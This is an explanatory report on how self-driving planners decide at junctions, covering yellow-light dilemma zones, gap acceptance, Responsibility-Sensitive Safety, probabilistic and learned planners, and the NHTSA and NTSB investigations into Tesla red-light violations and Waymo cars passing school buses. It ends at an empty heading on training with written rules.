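A zone of 4 metres hardly matters, since a car 42 metres away can stop by braking at 3.5 m/s² instead of 3. The stricter rule is harder to program. In Maierhofer and colleagues' version of the German rules, a car must wait in front of the junction when the light is yellow. Taken literally, this would make a car 30 metres away brake at 6 m/s², and one 22 metres away at 12 m/s², which is more than its tyres can manage. The planner needs an exception for cars that cannot reasonably stop, and someone has to choose the braking limit that triggers it.

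The zone widens again when the car doesn't know how much yellow time is left, for example because a lorry hid the light until it had already changed. If one second has passed, the car can enter before red only from within 28 metres, but it still needs 46 metres to stop, so the zone grows from 4 metres to 18.

How the driver behind will react is also uncertain. In *Investigating Personalized Driving Behaviors in Dilemma Zones* (2024), one driver seldom stopped if the light changed when they were within 70 metres of the line, while another was willing to brake from 40 metres. A car that stops correctly may therefore surprise a follower who expected it to go.

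*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware's decisions in a simulated copy of a test track at the University of Michigan. Autoware was given the true positions of other road users, so missed or misplaced objects cannot explain its mistakes. It made the right choice in all 40 yellow-light situations, each run three times, but it approached at only 5 m/s (18 km/h). At that speed, a car that takes one second to start braking stops in about 9 metres and covers 15 metres during a three-second yellow, so it can always either stop or enter before the light turns red.

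### Waiting for a gap

A left turn is unprotected when the turning car has no green arrow and oncoming traffic can keep moving. The car has to wait for a gap in that traffic, usually measured as the time until the next oncoming vehicle reaches the point where their paths cross.

Suppose the car starts from rest, accelerates at 2 m/s² and must travel 16 metres before its rear bumper leaves the oncoming lane. That takes √(2 × 16 / 2) = 4 seconds. With half a second to respond and a margin of 1.5 seconds, the car needs a gap of at least 6 seconds. An oncoming car at 50 km/h must then be at least 83 metres away, and one at 70 km/h at least 117 metres.

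An error in the estimated speed of an oncoming car can eliminate the safety margin. If the software estimates 50 km/h when the true speed is 70, it may start the turn when the oncoming car is 83 metres away. That car arrives after 4.3 seconds, but the turning car takes 4.5 seconds to clear the oncoming lane.

A larger margin protects against such errors but lengthens the wait. If vehicles arrive at random at an average rate of q per second, the average wait for a gap of T seconds is (e^(qT) − 1 − qT)/q.

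| Smallest acceptable gap | Average wait, 600 oncoming vehicles an hour | Average wait, 1,200 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 4 s | 13 s |
| 8 s | 9 s | 32 s |
| 10 s | 16 s | 71 s |

Upstream traffic lights bunch vehicles together, so actual waits will differ, but they still grow faster than the margin. A planner that requires a longer gap whenever it is uncertain may hardly ever turn at a busy junction.

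Caution also doesn't guarantee safety. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Autoware crashed in 2.6% of unprotected left turns, although the team put its approach in the most cautious of five categories in 66% of those turns. It crashed in 32% of right turns into the path of a car going straight. The team designed the situations so that a car could avoid a crash, but drew more of them from the hardest range, so these rates don't apply to everyday traffic.

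### Who goes first

At an all-way stop in the United States, the first car to arrive goes first, and if two arrive together, the one on the left gives way. At a two-way stop, the car has to wait for a gap in the cross traffic, which doesn't stop.

Maierhofer and colleagues expressed the equivalent German rules as priority numbers. A car going straight on a priority road gets 5, and one turning off it gets 4. A car coming from a road without signs gets 3, one at a yield sign gets 2, and one at a stop sign gets 1. The car with the higher number goes first, so a car turning left from a priority road gives way to an oncoming car going straight. If two cars from unsigned roads meet, both have 3, and the one coming from the right goes first. If such cars arrive from all four directions at once, each has another on its right, and the rule doesn't determine which goes first. Drivers settle this by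 waving or edging forward, which a planner has to recognise or imitate.

Having the right of way doesn't guarantee that others will yield. In Liu and colleagues' roundabout tests, Autoware had the right of way over merging cars but responded to them only once they were in its path, and it crashed in 46% of these runs. The team found a similar problem on a test track, where a physical car running Autoware shared the road with simulated traffic. When a simulated car ran a red light, Autoware, which had a green, braked too late to avoid it. A more careful driver might have slowed earlier in both cases.

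### What the car cannot see

A parked van can hide a pedestrian from every sensor on the car. To be sure of stopping, the car must be able to do so within the distance d at which a hidden person could first appear. With a response time r and a deceleration a, this limits its speed to

v = a(√(r² + 2d/a) − r)

If a car takes half a second to respond and its emergency braking is 7 m/s², the formula limits its speed to 41 km/h where a person could appear 15 metres ahead, and to 20 km/h where a person could appear 5 metres ahead. Applying the formula to every parked car would keep traffic at or below 20 km/h on many city streets.

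Hidden vehicles cause a similar problem at junctions. A car that needs a 6-second gap must be able to see 83 metres along the cross street if traffic there travels at 50 km/h. If a building cuts the view to 40 metres, the car can detect in time only vehicles slower than 24 km/h. Drivers deal with this by creeping forward until they can see farther. However far the car can see, a fast enough vehicle could still arrive from beyond its view, so the planner has to assume a maximum speed for traffic it cannot see, and a speeding driver may exceed it.

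### Written rules

Engineers have three main ways to turn all this into a decision: they can write rules, have the car calculate with probabilities, or train a network on examples. Rules are the easiest to inspect. Many researchers write them in temporal logic, which adds terms for time to ordinary logic. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) explains its main operators as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example,

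always (red → (not enter until green))

means that whenever the light is red, the car stays out until it turns green. Such formulas can have surprising consequences. In the standard definition, "until" also requires the light to turn green at some point, so a recording that ends while the light is still red counts as a violation.

A computer can check a recorded drive or a planned path against these formulas. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) also proposes running formalised rules side by side to find conflicts between them.

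Translating legal language into formulas is the hard part. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) had four language-model generators translate Virginia's driving law, whose sections average 273 words. All four formulas had the same meaning for only 25% of the sections. After the team had the models revise formulas that differed in meaning, the formulas for 89 of the 106 sections it reviewed met a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness.

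Formal rules also leave out many common traffic conditions. Maierhofer and colleagues assume a clear view of the junction and don't cover pedestrians, cyclists or congestion.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of formal rules for automated cars does deal with hidden road users. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) while working at Mobileye. Its aim is that a car should never cause an accident, since no car can rule out being hit by others. The rule for following another vehicle sets a minimum distance:

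d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + a_acc·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's response time. The formula covers the worst case when the front car brakes at up to b_max and the rear car accelerates at up to a_acc until it responds, then brakes at b_min or harder. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

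If both cars travel at 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, a_acc = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 6.9 + 0.3 + 27.7 − 12.1, or about 23 metres. When the gap is shorter than this, the rear car must brake by at least b_min after its response time.

Under RSS, one route at a junction has priority over the other. A car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other route, and as long as it can stop in time, the car with priority may drive normally. A green light gives priority over routes with a red light, but a car with a green light must still not hit one that is already stuck in the junction. If another driver breaks the rules, the car must take evasive action when it can do so without causing another crash. In the red-light test, RSS would have required Autoware to avoid the other car if such a manoeuvre was possible.

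RSS requires the car to assume that a hidden road user may be present, moving at any speed up to a reasonable limit that depends on the place and on who has priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that without such a limit, no one could merge past a blind corner. They prove that no collisions occur if everyone follows the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a computer-checked proof for the rule on following another car.

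The main objection is that these proofs hold only if the car perceives the road correctly and other drivers brake no harder than assumed. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs about 25 metres and may hit it. If the rear car overestimates the gap by three metres, it may already be too close and not respond. If it fails to detect the front car, it never applies the formula.

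The authors reply that some limit on assumed braking is unavoidable and that regulators should choose it. An infinite b_max would make the car treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. The required distance in the example would be 35 metres, which they consider too defensive for normal traffic. Their reply is reasonable, because every driver assumes some limit, and others can at least dispute a published one.

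Their answer on perception is weaker because it depends on subsystems failing independently. They propose using at least two subsystems to detect each object, with a target of one fatality in a billion hours. If each subsystem failed dangerously about once in 30,000 hours, and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But heavy rain can impair cameras and lidar together, and then multiplying the two rates is no longer valid. Later work has tried to build perception uncertainty into the driving rules. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) lists one such method, called PURSS.

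The legal status of RSS is also disputed. It is intended as an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. Maierhofer and colleagues object that RSS has no legal basis because it doesn't derive from national law.

### Planning with probabilities

A planner can also account for uncertainty directly. It assigns a probability to each possible state of the road, updates them as new sensor data arrive, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Researchers call this a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

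Suppose a car is waiting to turn left, and an oncoming car is indicating that it will turn off before their paths cross. The planner estimates a 10% chance that the oncoming car will go straight on despite its indicator. If the penalty is 1,000 for a crash and 5 for waiting, going now has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. This is more than 5, so the car waits.

The self-driving car then sees the oncoming car slow down. If cars that are about to turn slow down in a given second 80% of the time, and cars going straight do so 5% of the time, the chance that this one is going straight falls to 0.7%. The expected cost of going is now about 7, still more than the cost of waiting. After the oncoming car slows for another second, the expected cost of going falls to 0.4, and the self-driving car turns.

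Unlike a fixed 6-second rule, this planner accounts for the value of waiting for more information. But its decisions are good only if its probabilities are accurate. If half of the drivers who go straight also slow down as they near the junction, the chance after two seconds is 4%, and the true expected loss from turning is 42 rather than 0.4.

The calculation also grows quickly with the number of vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe each vehicle by its position, speed and acceleration, both along and across the lane. If each of these six quantities can take ten values, one vehicle has a million possible states and five vehicles together have 10³⁰. Practical planners therefore examine only a small number of likely futures, and may leave out an important one.

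### Learning when to go

With a learned policy, engineers don't have to write down the rules or the probabilities. The policy can learn behaviors that are hard to specify, such as edging forward to show that the car intends to go, but engineers have no formula to check. *TrafficSignBench* lists right of way between interacting cars among the main unsolved problems for learned planners.

Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5, a version of Tesla's end-to-end system, on the physical track. A dummy car turned left across its path in five runs, and a dummy child crossed the road away from a crosswalk in another five. The Tesla avoided a collision in all ten. In simulation, Autoware had crashed in 56% of runs with the turning car and 79% with the pedestrian.

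This result favours the learned system, but ten runs are too few for a fair comparison. A car that crashed one time in five would still pass all ten about 11% of the time. Autoware faced 132 different situations of these two kinds, each three times, and the Tesla approached at a different speed. Both kinds of situation test how a car reacts when another road user cuts across its path, rather than how it decides when to enter.

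### When the car never goes

A car that stops at a stop sign and never moves again breaks no rule about stopping, so formal specifications must also require progress, for example that the car eventually crosses the intersection.

In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) included this requirement when they tested version 7.0 of Apollo, an open-source Level 4 system from the Chinese company Baidu. Their tool analysed the structure of Apollo's planning code to find which driving situations can follow one another. It then varied another vehicle's behaviour in simulation and kept the variations that came closest to causing a problem. It flagged a run if the car crashed, stood still for too long, or failed to complete its trip or an emergency manoeuvre.

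The 20,635 tests produced 520 hazardous behaviours, which were traced to 15 causes. In at least 156 of the 520, the car stayed where it was.

One of these was a permanent stop at a stop sign. Apollo stops the car by placing an imaginary wall in front of it, and only the part of the program that handles stop signs can remove the wall. In the failing runs, the car tried to change lanes before a right turn, failed, and calculated a new route, which erased its planning history. Because the car's front bumper had already crossed the stop line, the software classified the situation as ordinary lane driving, so the wall stayed in place and the car never moved again. This fault accounted for 48 of the hazardous behaviours.

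Another 50 cases came from a check on lane spacing. Apollo allowed a lane change only if the lane centres were no more than 3.8 metres apart, but on the test map they were 3.88 metres apart. The car therefore could not reach its turning lane, and it did not warn the driver.

Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes, including both of these, and saw no side effects in later tests. The patches did not change the detector, which is good evidence that these faults were in planning. The cause of a third fault is less clear. Apollo reliably detected a stopped vehicle only from about 20 metres. That left ample room to brake, but its path optimiser prioritised comfort and did not brake hard enough.

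The tests do not show how often such faults occur on the road, because the tool searched for them deliberately. They also included no yield signs and only one other vehicle, always travelling in the same direction, so they provide little evidence about gap acceptance or right of way. Even so, they revealed over a dozen causes in a relatively simple setting, which supports Popov and colleagues' view that it may be hard to demonstrate that a driving policy has a very low failure rate.

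A planner should resolve any uncertainty about crossing before the car reaches the stop line, if it can, because waiting there mostly loses time, while a car that stops inside the junction can also be hit from the side. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, Autoware began a left turn on green, then braked to a halt and blocked the traffic behind it. It had predicted that a car on the cross street would drive into its path, although that car faced a red light. Autoware's prediction software did not take the lights into account, a limitation documented in its manual. Liu and colleagues also cite reports that, in real traffic, Cruise robotaxis blocked intersections in San Francisco and caused severe disruption.

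## What went wrong in the red-light and school-bus cases?

Kim and colleagues could trace Apollo's faults because they had its code and could repeat each run. A federal investigator trying to learn why a production car ran a red light has to ask the manufacturer for its logs and may wait months for them. Until then, the evidence is mostly complaints, short crash reports and video, which show what the car did but seldom whether the software misread the signal, read it correctly and went anyway, or left a human too little time to step in.

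### Teslas at red lights

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25012, of traffic violations by Teslas with FSD engaged. It is separate from the investigation of crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's opening summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), estimates that the evaluation covers 2,882,566 cars and lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. All the cars had Level 2 systems, so a driver was responsible throughout.

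| Alleged behaviour | Owners' complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going through or setting off at a red light, or showing the wrong signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes, crossing a double yellow line, or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some reports belong in more than one row. Companies filed the crash reports under the Standing General Order, a federal order that requires them to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving.

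In all six red-light crash reports, the Tesla entered the junction against the light and collided with other vehicles. Four of the crashes caused injuries. At least some of the Teslas had first come to a complete stop.

When a car stops at a red light and then drives on while the light is still red, it may have detected the red light but then mistaken another lane's green light for its own, which is a perception error. It may instead have read the signal correctly and moved off because of a planning error. Or it may have stopped only because of a vehicle ahead and never detected the light.

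The car's screen can help show whether perception or the decision was at fault. Some owners complained that it showed the wrong signal colour, which suggests that perception failed. If the screen showed red while the car drove off, the fault would more likely lie in the decision. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in an end-to-end system the picture on the screen and the driving path may be separate outputs, and one can be right while the other is wrong.

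Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA, working with the state's police and transportation authority, concluded that the problem might be repeatable. That makes temporary causes such as glare less likely and suggests a lasting one, perhaps the position of the signals or an error in the map. NHTSA says Tesla has since acted to address the problem at that junction, but does not describe the repair. If Tesla corrected only the map entry for that junction, the error could still occur at others with the same layout.

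NHTSA is mainly interested in the driver's chance to intervene, which can come too late. A car approaching a red light at 50 km/h has to start braking 32 metres before the line to stop comfortably. If the driver notices at that point that the car isn't slowing, takes two seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car stops about nine metres past the line, inside the junction. If the car is instead waiting at the line and sets off at 2 m/s² while the light is still red, the same driver can stop it about five metres past the line. Some owners also said that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do.

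### Teslas in the wrong lane

Most reports of driving on the wrong side involve turns. Cars entered the opposing lanes during or just after a turn, or tried to turn onto a road against traffic despite wrong-way signs. Others crossed a double yellow line while going straight. NHTSA notes that some cars moved into an opposing lane with little notice to the driver.

These cases are even harder to attribute to one part of the system. A car that turns past a wrong-way sign may have missed the sign, or it may have detected the sign but followed a route that required the turn. A car that goes straight on from a turn-only lane may have missed the arrow on the road, or it may have read the arrow but failed to change lanes in time, much as Apollo's failed lane changes led to trouble later in the trip.

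### What NHTSA asked Tesla to explain

By 3 December 2025, when NHTSA sent Tesla its information request, the count had grown to 80, made up of 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. That is a 38% rise from 58, not the 60% that Electrek (2026) reports. Eighteen of the 22 additional reports were owners' complaints. The investigation had been in the news by then, so the increase may have come partly from owners who had learned where to complain.

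For each crash, the letter requires Tesla to provide a timeline, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, that could distinguish between the possible causes. It must show how the software classified signals, signs and lane markings, whether those classifications were accurate, and whether they conflicted with the map. It must also include the car's planned path, what the screen showed, any alerts, and how the driver used the wheel and pedals. Perception failed if the software logged a red light as green, whereas the decision was at fault if it logged the light as red but still planned a path through the junction.

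NHTSA also asks whether an attentive driver could have intervened, including when the system gave no adequate warning. Tesla can't settle that question just by showing that a driver was looking away, because even an attentive driver may have had too little time to intervene.

Tesla was slow to answer NHTSA's information request. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) reports that in January the company still had 8,313 records to read by hand, at about 300 a day. Many of these records were search results unrelated to any violation, so the figure is not a count of incidents. Tesla also objected that it was answering three large NHTSA requests at once.

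NHTSA then granted Tesla more extensions. In February, it gave the company until 9 March to hand over data and video files. In March, it moved the deadline for material on tests and design changes to 13 April and agreed that this material would cover only FSD (Supervised), although the evaluation also includes the earlier FSD (Beta). NHTSA set staged deadlines for the crash timelines, the last of which was 17 April. By early December 2026, 14 months after opening the case, the agency had not announced that it would upgrade or close it.

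### A death at a stop sign in New Jersey

On the evening of 6 July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left. The Civic's driver, 82-year-old Stephen Field, died, and all four people in the Tesla were hurt. State police said the Tesla had run the stop sign, and local news reports did not mention driver assistance.

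More than a year later, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) matched the crash to a report that Tesla had filed under the federal order. Tesla's report listed the car as a 2019 Model 3 and its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". Tesla also said it held data from the car, but it redacted three fields, and the public version does not show whether the system was Autopilot or FSD.

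Basic Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead, but it does not stop for stop signs unless the driver has also switched on Tesla's separate feature for them. If the car was running basic Autopilot alone, the software was not designed to stop for the sign, and stopping was entirely up to the driver. If it was running FSD, either its perception system missed the sign or its planner didn't act on it, and the driver didn't correct the error.

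Lambert argues that this was not an ordinary human-error crash, but the record is not enough to show that. The order covers crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres in that time, so the entry alone does not prove that the system was still on at the stop sign.

The 58 incidents also can't include this crash as a fatal one, because NHTSA counted no deaths when it opened PE25012 three months after the crash. If the car was using Autopilot, the crash would fall outside an evaluation of FSD. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further deaths for which federal records also leave it unclear which system was on.

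### The school-zone petition

A petition to NHTSA alleges that Tesla robotaxis operating without a supervising driver speed past schools. Any fault would therefore lie with the automated system or Tesla's oversight of it. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency received the petition on 23 September 2026, and it covers 2026 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles.

NHTSA is only deciding whether to grant a petition to investigate claims that Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones. Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026) describes this more accurately than the headline of Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026), which makes the case sound more advanced than it is. The petitioner's videos may establish that a car was speeding, but not which part of the system was at fault.

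### A school bus in Atlanta

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver, and the company owns them all, so it has much fuller records than a carmaker that relies on complaints. Even so, its school-bus case began with a single television report. In every US state, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. The stop arm is a folding stop sign on the side of the bus.

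On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board came out of a side street in Atlanta, on the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) for case PE25013, the car stopped at first, then turned right to clear the front corner of the bus. It then turned left across the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove toward the rear along the bus's whole left side, past the extended stop arm.

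Waymo said in a statement that the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, and had kept a safe distance from the children (The Washington Times, 2025). The viewing angle could explain why the car set off. It is a less convincing explanation for the rest of the manoeuvre, because US school buses also have red lights at the front, and the car then passed the stop arm itself. Even without seeing any lights, a driver who saw children leaving a school bus would have had reason to wait.

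### The recall and its cause

Waymo traced a group of similar incidents to a different kind of error in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it submitted on 10 December 2025. Waymo describes cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus, then went on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, it released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way. The feature had not caused this problem before the update.

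By this account, the failure was in the car's decision-making. The car had detected the bus and begun to yield, but a rule against blocking traffic overrode the rule to stay put. A planner needs some requirement to make progress, but here it took priority at the wrong moment. The fault was also hard to find by testing the old feature or the new predictions alone, because the feature became dangerous only when engineers changed the predictions it used.

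This explanation comes from Waymo, and the filing includes no test data. But it ties the behaviour to one specific software release, and Waymo's engineers found it while investigating a rise in how often its cars passed school buses. The first known event was on 22 September, the same date as the Atlanta incident. They may not be the same event, because Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and gives no location.

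Waymo decided on a repair on 30 October and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received the update weeks before Waymo filed the paperwork. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) wrongly reports that the recall removed them from the road.

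### Nineteen incidents in Austin

The most detailed outside record comes from the Austin Independent School District in Texas, whose buses have cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm. On 20 November 2025, the district wrote that it had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times* (2025) reports that in one of them, the car drove past while a student was still in the road.

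GovTech quotes the district's lawyer stressing that five of the 19 incidents happened after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo gave assurances about its software. The update did not reach every car until 17 November, so some or all of the five may have involved the old software, and they do not yet prove that the repair failed. However, Waymo reassured the district before it had finished the repair.

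Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Four days later, in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company agreed to the recall but kept its cars running because it considered its fixes sufficient. By early January, the district had counted 20 illegal passes.

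### A wrong answer from Michigan

Two more incidents followed in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. The first led to NTSB investigation HWY26FH007 and shows a different kind of failure. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the sequence of events.

Just before eight in the morning, in clear weather, a school bus stopped on an undivided road with two lanes each way and a turning lane, its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, an employee or contractor who advises the cars. While it waited, a fourth car went by.

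The agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. The car behind it followed, but nobody was hit.

The car's first decision was right, but the remote agent then answered its query incorrectly. This was mainly a failure of supervision, though the software contributed. It requested help with something it should have been able to determine from the car's own cameras, and it then moved the car while the stop arms were in view. Under the SAE definition that the NTSB uses, remote assistance is only information or advice, so the driving system still had to decide whether to go. The NTSB has not explained why the agent gave the wrong answer. The cause may have been a poor video image, a hurried glance or a misunderstanding of the question, and each would need a different remedy.

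Nearly six weeks earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had asked Waymo for the criteria by which the car or its remote staff may decide to pass a stopped school bus. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised wider concerns about the use of remote staff. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the Austin incidents. Its inquiry includes the 14 January event, which involved a bus on a special-needs route.

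The recall repair could not have prevented the 12 January incident as the NTSB describes it. Cars with the recalled software moved off because the software wrongly classified them as blocking someone, whereas this car waited for advice and received a wrong answer.

### Did the repair work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed PE25013 and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall was adequate, and can lead to a demand for a new or wider one. The agency opened this one because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished updating the fleet. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

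Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports the same claim. The claim is encouraging if it is complete, but about two and a half of those months fell in the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A citation also requires a police officer or a camera to catch the violation, so some incidents may have gone uncited.

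NHTSA's finding can also be interpreted in more than one way. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the repair was complete, and the period after the repair was much longer. Suppose there were ten incidents a month for two months before the repair and three a month for eight school months after it. Most incidents would then have come after the repair (24, compared with 20 before), even though the monthly rate fell by 70%. If the fleet was growing, the rate per mile would have fallen further.

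Still, it is hard to call a repair adequate when robotaxis continue to pass school buses several times a month. The later incidents may have come from the original fault, from remote staff or from something else. Waymo's case is much stronger if the original fault is gone, but NHTSA has not published the breakdown of causes that would show whether it is.

### What the counts leave out

As with the poor-visibility crashes, calculating a rate for Tesla's violations requires the number of miles driven with FSD engaged, and preferably also the number of red lights the cars met. To use invented mileages as an example, the 58 incidents would amount to one every 17 million miles if the cars had driven one billion miles, or one every 86 million if they had driven five billion. If only one violation in 50 led to a report, the true interval would be 50 times shorter, or about 345,000 miles in the first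 case. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the actual mileage, month by month.

Calculating Waymo's incident rate requires the number of stopped school buses its cars meet, which NHTSA has also requested. In a January 2026 statement quoted by Education Week (2026), the company's chief safety officer wrote that its cars safely navigate "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. Dividing the 20 incidents from one autumn by that figure would not give a meaningful rate, because the incidents come from one school district and the encounters from every city Waymo serves.

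Reports about the companies also reach NHTSA by different routes. A Tesla that runs a red light without a crash enters the record only if its driver complains or someone films it, and a driver who brakes in time may never report anything. In Austin, cameras on school buses record violations that nobody would notice in a district without them, which may be one reason Austin documented 19 and Atlanta's schools only six. NHTSA opened the Waymo case with one known incident but judged that there were probably others, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

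Human drivers also pass school buses, which gives a rough comparison for the robotaxis' record. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers, and Waymo's safety board considered how often people pass school buses before deciding on the recall. A high rate among human drivers does not excuse the robotaxis. A software fault can endanger children at more stops than one careless driver can, because the whole fleet shares it.

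Some of the missing information exists but is confidential. In the public copy of Waymo's response to NHTSA in a related school-zone case, the answers to several questions are blank. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA also withheld the total number of incidents when it opened the recall query, and listed only eight Austin citations separately. So the "majority" that came after the software fix could be 11 of 20 incidents or 190 of 200.

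## Do models that drive straight from images obey signs?

Waymo's engineers could trace the school-bus fault to one feature and the predictions it used because these were separate parts of the software. An end-to-end model has no component that has to output the label "stop sign". It may stop at nearly every stop sign, but when it misses one, engineers may have only the input images and the output path to examine. Tesla's FSD is such a model, but the public reports of its red-light violations don't explain them, so most of the evidence comes from research models. These respond to signs, but less reliably than their overall driving scores would lead one to expect. The explanations some of them generate are also a poor guide to why the car acted.

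### What imitation teaches

Imitation learning penalises the distance between the network's path and the one a human driver took, and the penalty has no term for signs. The network learns to respond to a stop sign only if doing so makes its predictions more accurate, and other cues, such as a painted line or the brake lights of the car in front, may work nearly as well.

Suppose that in 95 of every 100 recorded stops at a stop sign, the road also visibly ends at a wider road. A network that reacts only to the road layout predicts those 95 stops correctly, so it gains little from learning to detect the small sign at the other five. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The network would run the sign in those five places and might stop at similar junctions that have no sign.

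Most research on end-to-end driving has concentrated on vehicles and pedestrians. Yet *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found at least one sign or light in 58% to 65% of the scenes in two widely used datasets. The team trained several existing models to output the position and type of each sign and light as well as the path. In closed-loop tests on the simulated Bench2Drive routes, the driving score of one model, VAD, rose from 42.3 to 56.4, and its success rate rose from 15% to 21% of routes. The team had also given VAD a description of how the lanes connect, so signs and lights may explain only part of the gain.

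A test on NAVSIM-v2, which scores short predicted paths starting from recorded scenes, separates the effects better. The basic planner scored 25.1. Training on lights alone raised this to 26.7, and training on lights and signs raised it to 28.9. When the network had to locate signs and lights but not identify them, it scored only 26.2, so identifying them mattered as well as locating them. Compliance with traffic lights rose only from 98.0% to 98.9% in the harder stage of the test, while the share of runs without a collision rose from 77.7% to 80.9%. A model's overall score can therefore improve without the model becoming much better at obeying signals.

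Engineers can check the extra output as an intermediate result. But the network may identify a sign correctly in that output and still produce a path that ignores it, just as a Tesla's screen may show the right signal while the car drives on.

### Cues that stand in for the sign

In recorded driving, a driver near a stop sign has often begun to brake, so a model that receives the car's speed and deceleration can predict further slowing without any camera image of the sign. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites models that achieved competitive results using only the car's motion and route. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, one such network scored 65.6 on an earlier version of NAVSIM, against 84.1 for a camera-based planner and 94.8 for human drivers. Another, AD-MLP, succeeded on none of the Bench2Drive routes, where no human driver starts the braking for it.

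Models that take in text can learn shortcuts from it too. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared versions of a driving model trained with and without images, written reasoning and the background text in the prompt. Planning could stay strong without the images or the reasoning but got worse without the background text.

Other shortcuts come from objects that usually appear together. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) altered a roadworks scene in the CARLA simulator. When the cones were removed but the main warning sign was left, the paper's planner did not react. When the roadworks were moved to the side of the lane, it changed its path anyway. The planner works from a list of nearby objects instead of images, so a missed detection can't explain the failure. It had learned to react to the cones, which accompanied the sign in every construction scene in the simulator.

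Models can also learn to use other traffic as a cue. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that driving models performed worse when researchers removed all other vehicles, although an empty road should be easier. A model that has learned to stop when other cars stop may not stop at a sign when it arrives alone.

Training can overcome these shortcuts. In *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a planner trained specifically to follow signs succeeded in 72.8% of runs. Its success rate fell to 15.4% when researchers removed the signs' identities from its input, so it must have been using the signs.

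### Training on written rules

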